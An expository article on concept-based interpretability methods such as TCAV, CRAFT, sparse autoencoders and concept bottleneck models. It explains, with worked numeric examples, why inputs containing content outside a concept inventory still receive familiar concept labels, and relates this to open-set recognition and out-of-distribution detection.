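# Concept-based explanations of inputs that match no discovered concept

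## What a concept inventory is and how an input can fall outside it

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods describe a network's internal state using properties people can name, such as stripes, wheels or bone spurs. Most of these methods use a list of concepts that researchers compile before the network goes into use, but a deployed network will eventually receive an input containing something that is not on the list.

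In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) showed a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50 classified it as "shovel". CRAFT, an explanation method that draws its concepts from the classifier's training images, listed the two concepts that most influenced this result as "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The training images probably contained no astronaut's trousers, so CRAFT would have had no concept for them.

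"Dirt" is roughly right, since lunar soil resembles it, and "ski pants" is wrong, but a reader who had only the explanation could not know this. It is also unclear why "ski pants" appeared. The classifier may have processed the spacesuit just as it processes ski pants, which is how Fel and colleagues interpret the case. The label would then describe the classifier well, even though it misdescribes the photograph. Alternatively, the classifier may have detected something distinct, and "ski pants" was only the closest concept available.

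### Activations and concept vectors

For a given input, each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activation. In ResNet-50, the layer just before the final classification produces 2,048 numbers per image, so each image corresponds to a point in 2,048-dimensional space. Researchers often write the network as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the input x into the activation a = g(x) and h turns the activation into the answer.

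A concept vector is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one human-readable concept. A concept score is the number a method assigns to a concept for a given input, such as how far the input's activation extends along the concept vector. The concept inventory is the full, fixed list of concepts, with their vectors and labels.

A vector and its label are separate things. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, reserves the word "feature" for a number that a unit computes and "concept" for a description in ordinary language. Even for familiar inputs, a label can fail to describe everything its vector encodes. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that anyone who labels a vector "striped" assumes the word describes it fully, when the vector may also encode red.

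### Four families of methods

An analyst builds a concept activation vector from examples of a chosen concept. To obtain a vector for "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gather photographs of striped objects and a second set of random photographs, run both through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the separating plane. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) then measures how fast the network's score for a class, such as zebra, would change if the activation moved a tiny step along v. This rate is the directional derivative ∇hₖ(a) · v, where hₖ is the score for class k. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive. Because any set of images yields a vector, even if that vector is meaningless,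 Kim and colleagues repeat the training against different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from one half. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and some experiments used as few as 30 images from a search engine. The inventory therefore contains only concepts for which the analyst thought to collect examples, and Kim and colleagues concede that an interpretation will "unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts".

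CRAFT uses matrix factorisation to find concepts without hand-picked examples. Fel and colleagues take the training images that the network assigned to one class, including misclassified ones, cut them into crops, and compute an activation for each crop. They stack these activations as the rows of a matrix A and search for two smaller non-negative matrices, U and W, whose product UWᵀ is as close to A as possible. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U records how much of every concept one crop contains. People name a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and solves only for the non-negative concept amounts u that minimise ‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖², where g(x) is the image's activation. It can therefore describe a photograph from the Moon using concepts found in pictures classified as shovels.

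A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns its vectors from activations, but usually learns far more of them. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation a and computes a list z of concept scores, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each concept vector by its score and adds the results to produce â, a reconstruction of a. In notation slightly adapted from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), z = σ(Wᵀ(a − b₀) + b) and â = Dz + b₀. The columns of D are the concept vectors, and training sets D, W, b and b₀. The function σ enforces sparsity, and one common choice, TopK, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The inventory often has more vectors than the activation has numbers, on the hypothesis that a network packs many overlapping concepts into one space and uses only a few at a time.

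For language models, researchers record activations over a large text corpus without changing the model, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. One set of SAEs in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) was trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For image classifiers, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, passed the entire ImageNet training set through a classifier and trained a separate SAE on each of several layers. To label an entry, they gave GPT-5.5, a model that accepts images, the training images that activate the entry most strongly and asked it to describe what they have in common. The training images therefore determine both the vectors and the labels, so an entry that activates on a new kind of image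 keeps a label based on the old ones.

In a concept bottleneck model, the inventory is part of the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one component to predict named concepts from the input and another to predict the answer from those concepts alone, so each training example needs concept annotations as well as the right answer. Their model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays uses 10 concepts that radiologists had assessed, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Their bird model uses 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The need for annotations held back early concept bottleneck models, but according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which presents a newer bottleneck method, models such as CLIP that learn to match images with text have removed this constraint. A developer can now write the concepts as phrases and use the image-text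 model to score them, though someone still has to choose the phrases.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) puts all four families in a common notation. In this notation, matrix factorisation and SAEs each have an encoder that maps an activation a to concept scores and a decoder that maps the scores back to an approximate activation â. The residual a − â is the part of the activation that the inventory does not reproduce. The unexplained share is the squared length of the residual divided by the squared length of the activation, ‖a − â‖² / ‖a‖².

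### Four kinds of departure

An input can depart from an inventory in four ways, and a good explanation would look different in each case.

The astronaut's suit is a novel concept, meaning that no entry in the inventory stands for it. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) gives microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, as further examples for ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has no class for either. But novelty depends on the inventory, not the training data. Fences are novel if no analyst made an entry for them, even if the training images are full of them. An analyst can also give TCAV a concept that the training data lacked, and that concept is then in the inventory. When a concept is novel, the correct report is that nothing in the inventory fits it.

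A new combination consists of known concepts that have not occurred together before. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so the 200 species supply at most 200 combinations of the 112 attributes. A bird with a familiar beak and familiar wings that have not appeared together before needs no new entry in the inventory, and every concept in its explanation can be correct.

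A known concept can also look different from one input to another. Ponde and colleagues compare street scenes from India and Turkey, which differ in vegetation, vehicles, road markings and surrounding infrastructure. Both show roads, so an explanation should report a road for both. Finally, an input may have no content, as when a faulty sensor produces random noise, and the correct list of concepts is then empty.

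Whether an input is a novel concept or a new combination of known ones depends on how specific the inventory's concepts are. A spacesuit is largely a new combination if the inventory has entries for white fabric, visors and backpacks, but a novel concept if it has entries only for whole garments. Rangoli raises the same difficulty because, as Ponde and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier's training data may well have included similar patterns even if the classifier did not learn rangoli as such.

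### Open-set recognition and its measures

Researchers have long studied a similar problem with classes instead of concepts. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) explains that an ordinary classifier learns a fixed set of classes and assigns every later input to the most likely of them. Open-set recognition requires a system to classify the known classes correctly and to reject inputs from any other class as unknown. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) gives the example of a system trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, which must still classify those digits correctly and mark 2s and 3s as unknown.

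A concept inventory is closed in much the same sense, because a method computes scores only for the concepts in the inventory. The parallel is imperfect because a classifier of this kind gives each image only one class, while an image contains many concepts. In the Moon photograph, the dirt is familiar but the clothing is not, so labeling the whole image "unknown" would discard the part that the inventory describes fairly well.

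The same literature calls inputs in-distribution if they come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two causes of OOD inputs. Under semantic shift, new kinds of content appear, so the set of correct labels changes. Under covariate shift, the labels stay the same and only the appearance of the inputs changes, for example in style. A novel concept is an example of semantic shift, while Turkish roads are an example of covariate shift for a system that has learned from Indian roads. New combinations and noise fit these two categories less clearly.

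Researchers disagree about what a detector should do under covariate shift. Yang and colleagues call detecting it controversial, because developers normally want a classifier to cope with a change of style. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be wiser to refuse anything unusual. In the fullest setting of the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an ideal system accepts familiar objects that look different. Karmacharya and colleagues count such images as OOD and credit a detector for flagging them, so flagging them can improve a detector's result in one study and worsen it in another. The OpenOOD convention seems better suited to finding missing concepts, since a Turkish road still fits the concept of a road.

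Most detectors give each input a familiarity score and reject inputs below a threshold. A common measure of their quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a random familiar input higher than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%, whereas random scoring would average 50%.

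FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower values are better. A detector can do well on AUROC and very badly on FPR95. If 90% of familiar inputs score above every unfamiliar input and the other 10% score below every one, the AUROC is 90%. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of familiar inputs also accepts every unfamiliar input, so the FPR95 is 100%.

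To measure the quality of an explanation, which neither number describes, Karmacharya and colleagues use concept agreement, the share of reported concepts that a judge finds consistent with the input. The judge, GPT-5.5, is instructed to reject a concept only if it clearly does not describe the image, so the measure is lenient.

### Three places where novelty can disappear

First, the model may not distinguish the input's content from something else. If g produces the same activation for a spacesuit as for ski pants, no method that starts from the activation can separate them. *FastCAV* (2025), which computes concept activation vectors faster, follows Kim and colleagues in treating whether a network has learned a concept as testable: if a linear classifier separates the concept's examples from random images poorly at some layer, the network has not sufficiently learned the concept there.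 Koh and colleagues likewise warn that explaining a finished model through concepts can fail when the model never learned them. But the test requires examples of the concept, so nobody can run it in advance for content they did not anticipate.

Even when the model represents the new content, the inventory may not contain it. Suppose the spacesuit adds its own component to the activation. The part of that component that the existing concept vectors can reproduce goes into their scores, where it looks like evidence for familiar concepts, and only the rest goes into the residual.

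The explanation shown to a user may then leave out the residual. CRAFT's explanation of the Moon photograph shows the two most influential concepts and where they lie in the image. ICE, an earlier matrix factorisation method that Kůr and colleagues analyse, displays a similarity score, a weight and a contribution for each concept. Kůr and colleagues note that such contributions describe the prediction the network would make from the reconstructed activation, h(â), which may differ from its actual prediction, h(a). They prove that, over a chosen distribution of inputs, the root-mean-square gap between the two predictions is at most L times the root-mean-square length of the residual, where L limits how fast the output of h can change as the activation changes. Because this bound concerns an average, a small average residual on ImageNet photographs does not guarantee a small gap for one photograph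 from the Moon. For a single input, the gap is at most L times the length of that input's own residual, which the method can compute but neither display includes.

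## Why the methods name known concepts for any input

How concept scores are calculated is enough to explain why unfamiliar inputs receive familiar labels. Suppose a layer produces only three numbers, and inventory A has two concept vectors, d₁ = (1, 0, 0) for "stripes" and d₂ = (0, 1, 0) for "grass". The third number responds to content missing from the inventory. A striped object that also has this content produces the activation (3, 0, 4).

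The simplest concept score is the inner product of the activation and the concept vector, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. For the activation (3, 0, 4), stripes score 3 and grass scores 0, so stripes get 100% of the total. The closest reconstruction from the inventory is 3d₁ = (3, 0, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 4) and an unexplained share of 16/25, or 64%. A familiar image with the activation (3, 0, 0) gets the same scores and percentages, although its unexplained share is 0%.

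The table adds a third image, (0.2, 0, 4), which has almost nothing in common with stripes. The table's values hold if the network's score for "zebra" is h(a) = 2a₁ + a₃, the ReLU SAE subtracts 1 from each inner product, and the Top-K SAE keeps one score.

| Method | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 4) | (0.2, 0, 4) | When it returns no concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | stripes 3 | stripes 3 | stripes 0.2 | Only if someone sets a cut-off |
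| TCAV derivative for stripes | 2 | 2 | 2 | When adding the concept would not raise the class score |
| Non-negative factorisation | stripes 3 | stripes 3 | stripes 0.2 | When no concept vector has a positive inner product with the activation |
| ReLU SAE | stripes 2 | stripes 2 | none | When no score exceeds zero |
| Top-K SAE | stripes 3 | stripes 3 | stripes 0.2 | Never, unless a ReLU follows |
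| Share of total score | stripes 100% | stripes 100% | stripes 100% | Never; undefined if all scores are zero |
| Unexplained share | 0% | 64% | 99.8% | (not a concept score) |

### Inner products

The part of an activation at right angles to a concept vector does not affect their inner product, so the 4 in the third position does not change the score for stripes. If novel content adds a component n that is not at right angles to a concept vector v, the score for v changes by n · v, and the user sees only the total score.

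Methods that take concept vectors from a linear classifier are prone to naming known concepts in inputs that lack them. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that such a classifier uses any direction that helps it separate the examples, including directions unrelated to the concept. They added timestamps to some melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and trained a classifier to find the timestamp concept. Its vector partly used neurons that respond to other things. A simpler vector, the mean activation for images with the concept minus the mean for images without it, was closer to the true concept direction in every convolutional layer they tested, although the classifier's vector separated the examples better.

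Suppose a classifier learns the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) for stripes instead of (1, 0, 0). The activation (3, 0, 4) then scores 4.8 instead of 3, and (0, 0, 4), which has no stripes, scores 2.4 because the novel content now raises the stripes score. Using the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of examples as the direction reduces this risk but does not remove it, since the sets may differ on average in more than the concept.

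Cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, does change with the extra content. It is 1 for (3, 0, 0) and 0.6 for (3, 0, 4). But it is also 0.6 for (3, 4, 0), a striped object in grass, so a low value is not enough to tell whether the other content is novel. Kim and colleagues use cosine similarity to sort images by concept, and some image ranks first even if none of them matches the concept. They also train vectors that contrast two concepts, such as brown and black hair. The resulting score shows which of the two an image is closer to, but no value means "neither".

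### Sensitivity to a concept that is absent

The TCAV derivative, ∇hₖ(a) · v, measures how adding a little of a concept would affect the class score, not how much of the concept the activation already contains. In the example, the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit of stripes added, whether the image is striped, unstriped or blank. In a real network the derivative varies between activations, but it can still be positive where the concept is absent.

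A positive derivative does not show that the concept matters to the network's answers. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars, which were red or green independently of their orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, but TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers.

The TCAV score, the share of a class's images with a positive derivative, is also limited here because it describes the class, so a new photograph does not change it. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that such scores may not reflect why a network misclassified a particular image. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept. The derivative indicates use. An analyst can know both and still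 not know whether the concept is present in a new image.

Schnoor and colleagues also replace the 0 or 1 that TCAV assigns to each image with a smooth value, Φ(αS), where S is the derivative, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets the steepness. A derivative near zero then counts as about one half instead of flipping between 0 and 1. This makes the scores of borderline concepts more stable, but each image's value still depends only on the derivative.

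Schrouff and colleagues propose a score that does depend on the amount of the concept. They choose a baseline activation a′, average the slope along the path from a′ to a, and multiply that average by the distance travelled along the concept vector, (a − a′) · v. With a baseline of zero, stripes get 3 × 2 = 6 for (3, 0, 4) and 0 for (0, 0, 4), so the score can show that a concept is absent. The result depends on the baseline, though. One of their alternative baselines is the input's own activation minus a chosen amount λ of the concept. If λ is the same for all inputs, the distance is too, and stripes get 2λ in the example whether or not the image has any.

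### Factorisation and sparse autoencoders

In matrix factorisation methods such as CRAFT, the best-fitting concept amounts are all zero only if no concept vector has a positive inner product with the activation. CRAFT's concept vectors contain no negative numbers, and neither do activations after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inner product is therefore positive if the activation and a concept vector are both non-zero in at least one position. The method finds no concepts only if the activation is zero in every position where any concept vector is non-zero, which is unlikely when each image produces hundreds or thousands of numbers.

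The fit also assigns as much of the novel content as possible to known concepts. At the best fit, the residual has no positive inner product with any concept vector, because if it did, raising that concept's amount would improve the fit.

A ReLU SAE can return an empty list. Entry i of its inventory, often called a neuron, has the score max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ), where wᵢ is the entry's encoder vector and bᵢ its bias. A negative bias works as a threshold, which is why the table shows no concept for (0.2, 0, 4). Adding a neuron can shrink the region where none is active but never enlarge it. If the encoder vectors point in enough directions that any new direction has a positive inner product with at least one of them, a strong enough component in a new direction will always activate at least one neuron.

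In a Top-K SAE, the score a concept needs to appear in the explanation depends on the scores of the other concepts. With k = 1, the explanation of (0.2, 0, 4) includes its faint stripes because no other concept scores higher, but the explanation of (0.2, 3, 0), a picture of grass, omits the same faint stripes because grass scores higher. A Top-K SAE is therefore most likely to report weak resemblances when no known concept is strongly present, as may well happen with novel content. The Top-K SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) apply a ReLU after the selection, so they return at most k concepts and can return none. Without the ReLU, they would always return k.

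### Rescaling to 100%

Converting concept scores to percentages removes the last evidence that the scores were weak. Suppose three numbers represent the stripes, grass and novel content in an input, and the percentages cover only the two known concepts, stripes and grass. Stripes then receive 100% for both (3, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0, 4), although their raw score is 3 in the first and only 0.2 in the second. A concept's share can also rise because another known concept has gone. In (3, 3, 0), stripes and grass get 50% each. If novel content replaces the grass, giving (3, 0, 4), the share of stripes doubles while their score stays the same.

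Classifiers have the same problem with softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) show a picture of rocks that a network classified as "baseball", because some known class always has the highest probability. They also explain that an artificial image can get a high probability for one class because its scores for the others are low. In their experiments, only a small fraction of unknown images gave every class a low probability. Their replacement for softmax, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class and doesn't require the probabilities of the known classes to sum to 1. An explanation could similarly include the unexplained share in its total, so that (3, 0, 4) would be reported as 36% stripes and 64% unexplained.

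Visual-TCAV, by De Santis and colleagues, keeps only the positive contributions to a class score and rescales them. For the class whose score rises most above its score on an all-zero baseline, the rescaled contributions sum to 1, whether the rise was 2 or 20. The method then multiplies them by a map of where the concept appears in the image. Map values below a threshold become zero, so a concept can receive an attribution of zero.

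De Santis and colleagues set the lower limit using a set of random images. For each image, they compute the contraharmonic mean of the concept map (the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values), and they use the median of these means as the limit. The largest value on a map is at least as large as its contraharmonic mean, so about half or more of the random images will still show the concept somewhere. The limit removes weak responses but is far from a test of whether the concept is present.

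### How a larger inventory can hide novelty

Adding concepts might seem to solve the problem. Inventory B keeps stripes and grass and adds d₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "hedge" and d₄ = (0, −0.6, 0.8) for "gravel". The activation (3, 0, 4) now equals 3d₁ + 2.5d₃ + 2.5d₄ exactly:

(3, 0, 0) + (0, 1.5, 2) + (0, −1.5, 2) = (3, 0, 4).

The residual is now zero, but no entry represents the novel direction (0, 0, 1). The explanation previously contained one correct concept and left 64% of the activation unexplained. It now contains two wrong concepts as well. A user who judged the explanation by its residual would prefer the new version, even though it is worse.

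The blend is not unique. The same activation also equals 3d₁ + 3d₂ + 5d₄, which reads as stripes, grass and gravel. Both descriptions leave a residual of zero, so minimising the residual alone cannot decide between them. Adding a penalty on the sum of the scores would select the version with hedge, because its scores add up to 8 instead of 11, but that choice has nothing to do with what is in the picture.

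Novel content can also push out a correct concept. The inner products of (3, 0, 4) with the four vectors are 3 for stripes, 0 for grass and 3.2 each for hedge and gravel. A Top-K SAE that keeps the two highest of these scores reports hedge and gravel and drops stripes, the only concept the image contains. Zhang and colleagues use the term rank interference for the general effect, in which a neuron with a positive score stays inactive because other neurons score higher. They note that it can also help by removing concepts that do not belong.

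Limiting how many concepts a method may combine makes it harder to explain a novel input as a blend of known concepts. With inventory B, the best single concept leaves 59% of the activation unexplained, the best pair leaves 23%, and three concepts leave none. With inventory A, the unexplained share is 64% however many concepts the method may use. This residual, and any detector that relies on it, therefore depends on both the size of the inventory and the number of concepts a method may combine.

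Better algorithms for finding combinations can make the blend more convincing. Costa and colleagues build an SAE around matching pursuit, a procedure that selects the concept vector most aligned with the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. Applied to (3, 0, 4) with inventory B, it selects hedge (tied with gravel), then stripes, then gravel, and leaves only 1.8% unexplained. According to Costa and colleagues, further steps shrink the residual towards the part of the activation that no weighted sum of the concept vectors can reproduce. That part is (0, 0, 4) for inventory A and zero for inventory B.

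Their SAE kept getting better at reconstructing images of handwritten digits as its inventory of concepts grew, while SAEs that choose all their concepts at once stopped improving. The digits were familiar, so the experiment did not test how well the method reconstructs novel content. But a method that combines known vectors more effectively may also have more ways to approximate novel content.

A photograph of a striped object beside a hedge and gravel could also produce the activation (3, 0, 4). The three-concept explanation would be right for that photograph, but the arithmetic does not distinguish the two cases. Zhang and colleagues found a real example of such blends when they left one class of images out of an SAE's training and could still partly identify that class from combinations of the remaining entries.

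### Open space risk

A concept vector v from a linear classifier comes with a boundary, v · a + b = 0, and every activation a on one side of it counts as the concept. That side is a half-space, which has no outer limit. Even if an analyst's 30 photographs of stripes all have similar activations, the classifier also assigns "striped" to activations arbitrarily far from them.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call the danger of labelling this distant territory open space risk. Let f(x) be 1 where a classifier recognises a class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the part of the recognised region that lies far from the training data, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the class's training examples. The risk is then

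R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

the share of the recognised volume that lies far from any example. Suppose the examples lie within a distance of 1 from a point on a flat boundary in three dimensions, and S has a radius of 10 around the same point. The half-ball near the examples has one thousandth of the volume of the large half-ball, so the risk is 99.9%. It approaches 100% as S grows.

Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs. A raccoon is none of these, but it falls on the dog side of the boundary, and the classifier sets no limit on how far an image can be from known dogs. Mahdavi and Carvalho add that such classifiers usually treat distance from the boundary as confidence, so they can mislabel an unknown input far from all the data with very high confidence. Similarly, with the tilted stripes vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), the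 stripeless activation (0, 0, 4) scores 2.4, and (0, 0, 40) scores 24.

Scheirer and colleagues propose minimising open space risk together with the error on the training data. Their classifier adds a second boundary parallel to the first and recognises only the slab between them. This would exclude activations with extreme scores for stripes, but a slab is unbounded in every direction parallel to its two faces. A slab with faces at a₁ = 1 and a₁ = 5 would accept (3, 0, 0), (3, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 400). *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) describes later models that avoid this by lowering the probability of a class as an input moves away from the known data.

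Open space risk measures volume, not how often activations fall within it. A network may never produce most of the activations in a half-space, and mislabelling those does no harm. Bendale and Boult observe that the definition also doesn't specify how to measure distance or in which space; they measure it in a late layer of the network instead of among the pixels. A high value means that the labelling rule has no safeguard far from its examples, but the error rate depends on where unfamiliar inputs land.

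### The regions where SAE neurons are active

The same geometry applies to SAEs. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs instead of a direction, and compare this set with the inputs that activate a neuron. They show that a ReLU SAE neuron with a nonzero encoder vector is active on an open half-space, which is everything strictly on one side of a flat boundary. A label based on the most strongly activating training images therefore describes a small sample of an unbounded region.

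Labels can be too narrow even for ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues ran 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B on a vocabulary of tokens made up of English letters. For each letter, they looked for the most specific neuron that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A language model compared tokens that activated this neuron with tokens that did not and wrote a short rule. The rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when perfect, was 0.93 on a held-out sample but 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary. The sample did not contain the different kinds of token in their true proportions, so a label can score well on such a sample and still describe the neuron poorly.

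Several neurons together can mark out a smaller region. Zhang and colleagues define a unit as the set of inputs that activate every neuron in a chosen group. In a ReLU SAE, a unit is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In an artificial dataset with one concept surrounded by others, the best single neuron reached an F1 of 0.405, while a unit defined by seven neurons reached 0.887.

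### Separating a concept and approximating it

Whether a unit captures a concept depends on whether we compare them only on the data or also in the space around it. Zhang and colleagues say that a unit separates a concept if, within the data, it contains every example of the concept and nothing else. They say that the unit approximates the concept if it also matches the concept in the surrounding space, where there may be no data.

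Their theorems give conditions for suitable neurons to exist. A single ReLU neuron can separate a concept if and only if the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it, does not touch the closed convex hull of everything else in the data. For a unit with finitely many neurons, the concept's convex hull only has to avoid the other data and any point they come arbitrarily close to. Units can approximate a concept as closely as desired if and only if it is convex, apart from differences to which the chosen probability measure gives no weight. Closer approximations may need more neurons.

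A neuron can separate the known concepts perfectly and still be active on an input that matches none of them. Suppose the data consist of striped images with (a₁, a₂, a₃) near (3, 0, 0) and grass images near (0, 3, 0). A neuron that is active when a₁ > 1 separates the two groups without error and is also active at (3, 0, 4), which is far from both. Excluding that point takes a second neuron, such as one that is active only when a₃ < 1. But every image in the data has a₃ near zero, so the second neuron would be active on all of them. It would not improve the separation, and no test on these data could show that it was missing.

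Enclosing a concept on all sides takes many neurons. In a space of n dimensions, a non-empty intersection of n or fewer half-spaces extends to infinity in some direction. The image activations that Zhang and colleagues used have 768 dimensions, and their units had at most 20 neurons, so every non-empty ReLU unit in that experiment extended to infinity. They also prove that, for a smooth, curved convex region in r dimensions, the avoidable error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of neurons. Halving this bound takes twice as many neurons in three dimensions and 256 times as many in 17.

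Top-K SAEs do not follow the half-space rule, because competition between neurons can cut pieces out of a region, but their regions can also be unbounded. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one input, x, three neurons with scores 1, x + 2 and 2 − x, and k = 2. When x is between −1 and 1, the first neuron scores lower than both of the others, so it is inactive. Beyond that range it scores lower than only one of them, so it stays active however far x moves in either direction.

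An unbounded region may not contain the unfamiliar inputs that a network receives in practice. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, most artificially generated unfamiliar inputs fell outside the regions of the units they selected. The theorems establish only that suitable neurons can exist. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active concepts on the training activations, so the position of a boundary beyond those activations is a by-product of fitting them.

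## Whether the model represents the novel content at all

In the activation (3, 0, 4) from the examples above, the third number responds to the novel content. A real network may have no such number and produce (3, 0, 0) with or without the new content. In that case, adding entries to the inventory does not help.

A classifier may not represent the novel content of an input at all. To choose among k classes, it needs only log₂ k bits of information about an image, or about 10 bits for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) therefore expects training to remove information that does not help distinguish the known classes. Features of a novel object, such as a spacesuit, may survive because they resemble something useful, but training does not require the model to keep them.

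### The familiarity hypothesis

Most of the evidence comes from open-set recognition. A simple detector in that field uses a classifier's largest logit as its familiarity score. Logits are the class scores computed before softmax, and each is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. According to the 2022 familiarity hypothesis, this detector works mainly because novel objects lack familiar features. The network has learned to respond to parts and patterns of the known classes. A novel object triggers fewer of these responses, so the logits are lower, even if nothing in the network responds to the new content.

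Proponents of the hypothesis trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. On average, images from the known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, while images from the novel classes had about 6.

Another classifier, trained on eight kinds of object including birds, boats and trains, was used to test whether the missing activity concerned the object or its background. Blurring the object in each photograph showed which features weakened without it. The classifier was then tested on 857 photographs of unfamiliar objects, such as cats and buses. In the photograph with the smallest top logit, features related to the object lowered the logit by about 7.5 compared with the class average. Of this, 6.2 came from weak responses in features that normally detect the object and raise the logit. The same group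 of features accounted for nearly all the variation in novelty scores across the 857 photographs.

They also tested two predictions of the hypothesis. The first is that hiding a known object should make it look novel, and blurring the known objects did reduce the AUROC from 67% to 54%. The second is that more varied training should improve detection. They took 10 known and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and found that training on the other 80 classes as well raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%. The detector did not use the logits of the 80 extra classes, so the gain came from better features.

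The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training activations. If novel objects moved activations in new directions, this distance should detect them well. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 60%, compared with 88% for the largest logit.

The hypothesis also implies that detectors will miss a novel object beside a familiar one. The familiar object activates all the usual features, the largest logit stays high, and the detector accepts the photograph. The proponents argue that this would happen but do not test it. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, which would require a way to locate objects that the system does not recognise. Similarly, the soil in the Moon photograph resembles dirt and could make the detector treat the whole image as familiar despite the spacesuit.

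### Testing the activations separately from the detector

A detector can miss novel content even when the activations represent it. To test whether they do, Garrepalli trained a classifier, which he calls an oracle, on labeled activations from both known and novel images. A deployed system has no labeled novel examples, but if the oracle succeeds, the information must be in the activations. He also trained a second network on all the classes, including the novel ones, to see how much the same architecture could represent. The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement.

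| Network training | Detector | CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 novel) | CIFAR-100 (80 known classes, 20 novel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | Largest logit | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Known classes only | Oracle | 90.5% | 78.9% |
| All classes | Oracle | 98.7% | 80.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the activations contained much more information about novelty than detection by the largest logit used, though less than the architecture could have represented. On CIFAR-100, training on the novel classes added only two percentage points, so missing features do not seem to be the main difficulty there. The main difficulty may be the oracle. Garrepalli treats the oracle's result as an upper limit for any detector, but the oracle reached 78.9%, and a version that also had to name the known classes reached 80.3% on the same activations. An oracle's failure is therefore weaker evidence about what the activations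 contain than its success, which shows that the information is present.

Garrepalli also trained a network to both classify and reconstruct each image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the oracle's AUROC from 90.5% to 98.3%, but the AUROC of the standard detector, which uses the largest logit, rose only from 77.6% to 78.7%. The network had retained far more information about the novel classes, but the standard detector used almost none of it. A concept inventory could also miss this information, because its developers fit it to familiar images too.

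### The attenuation hypothesis and COSTARR

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest why the information goes unused. Many of the weights that a classifier uses to compute a logit are close to zero, because features that matter for one class are often irrelevant to another. Under their attenuation hypothesis, these small weights help separate the known classes but also suppress features that could distinguish known inputs from unknown ones.

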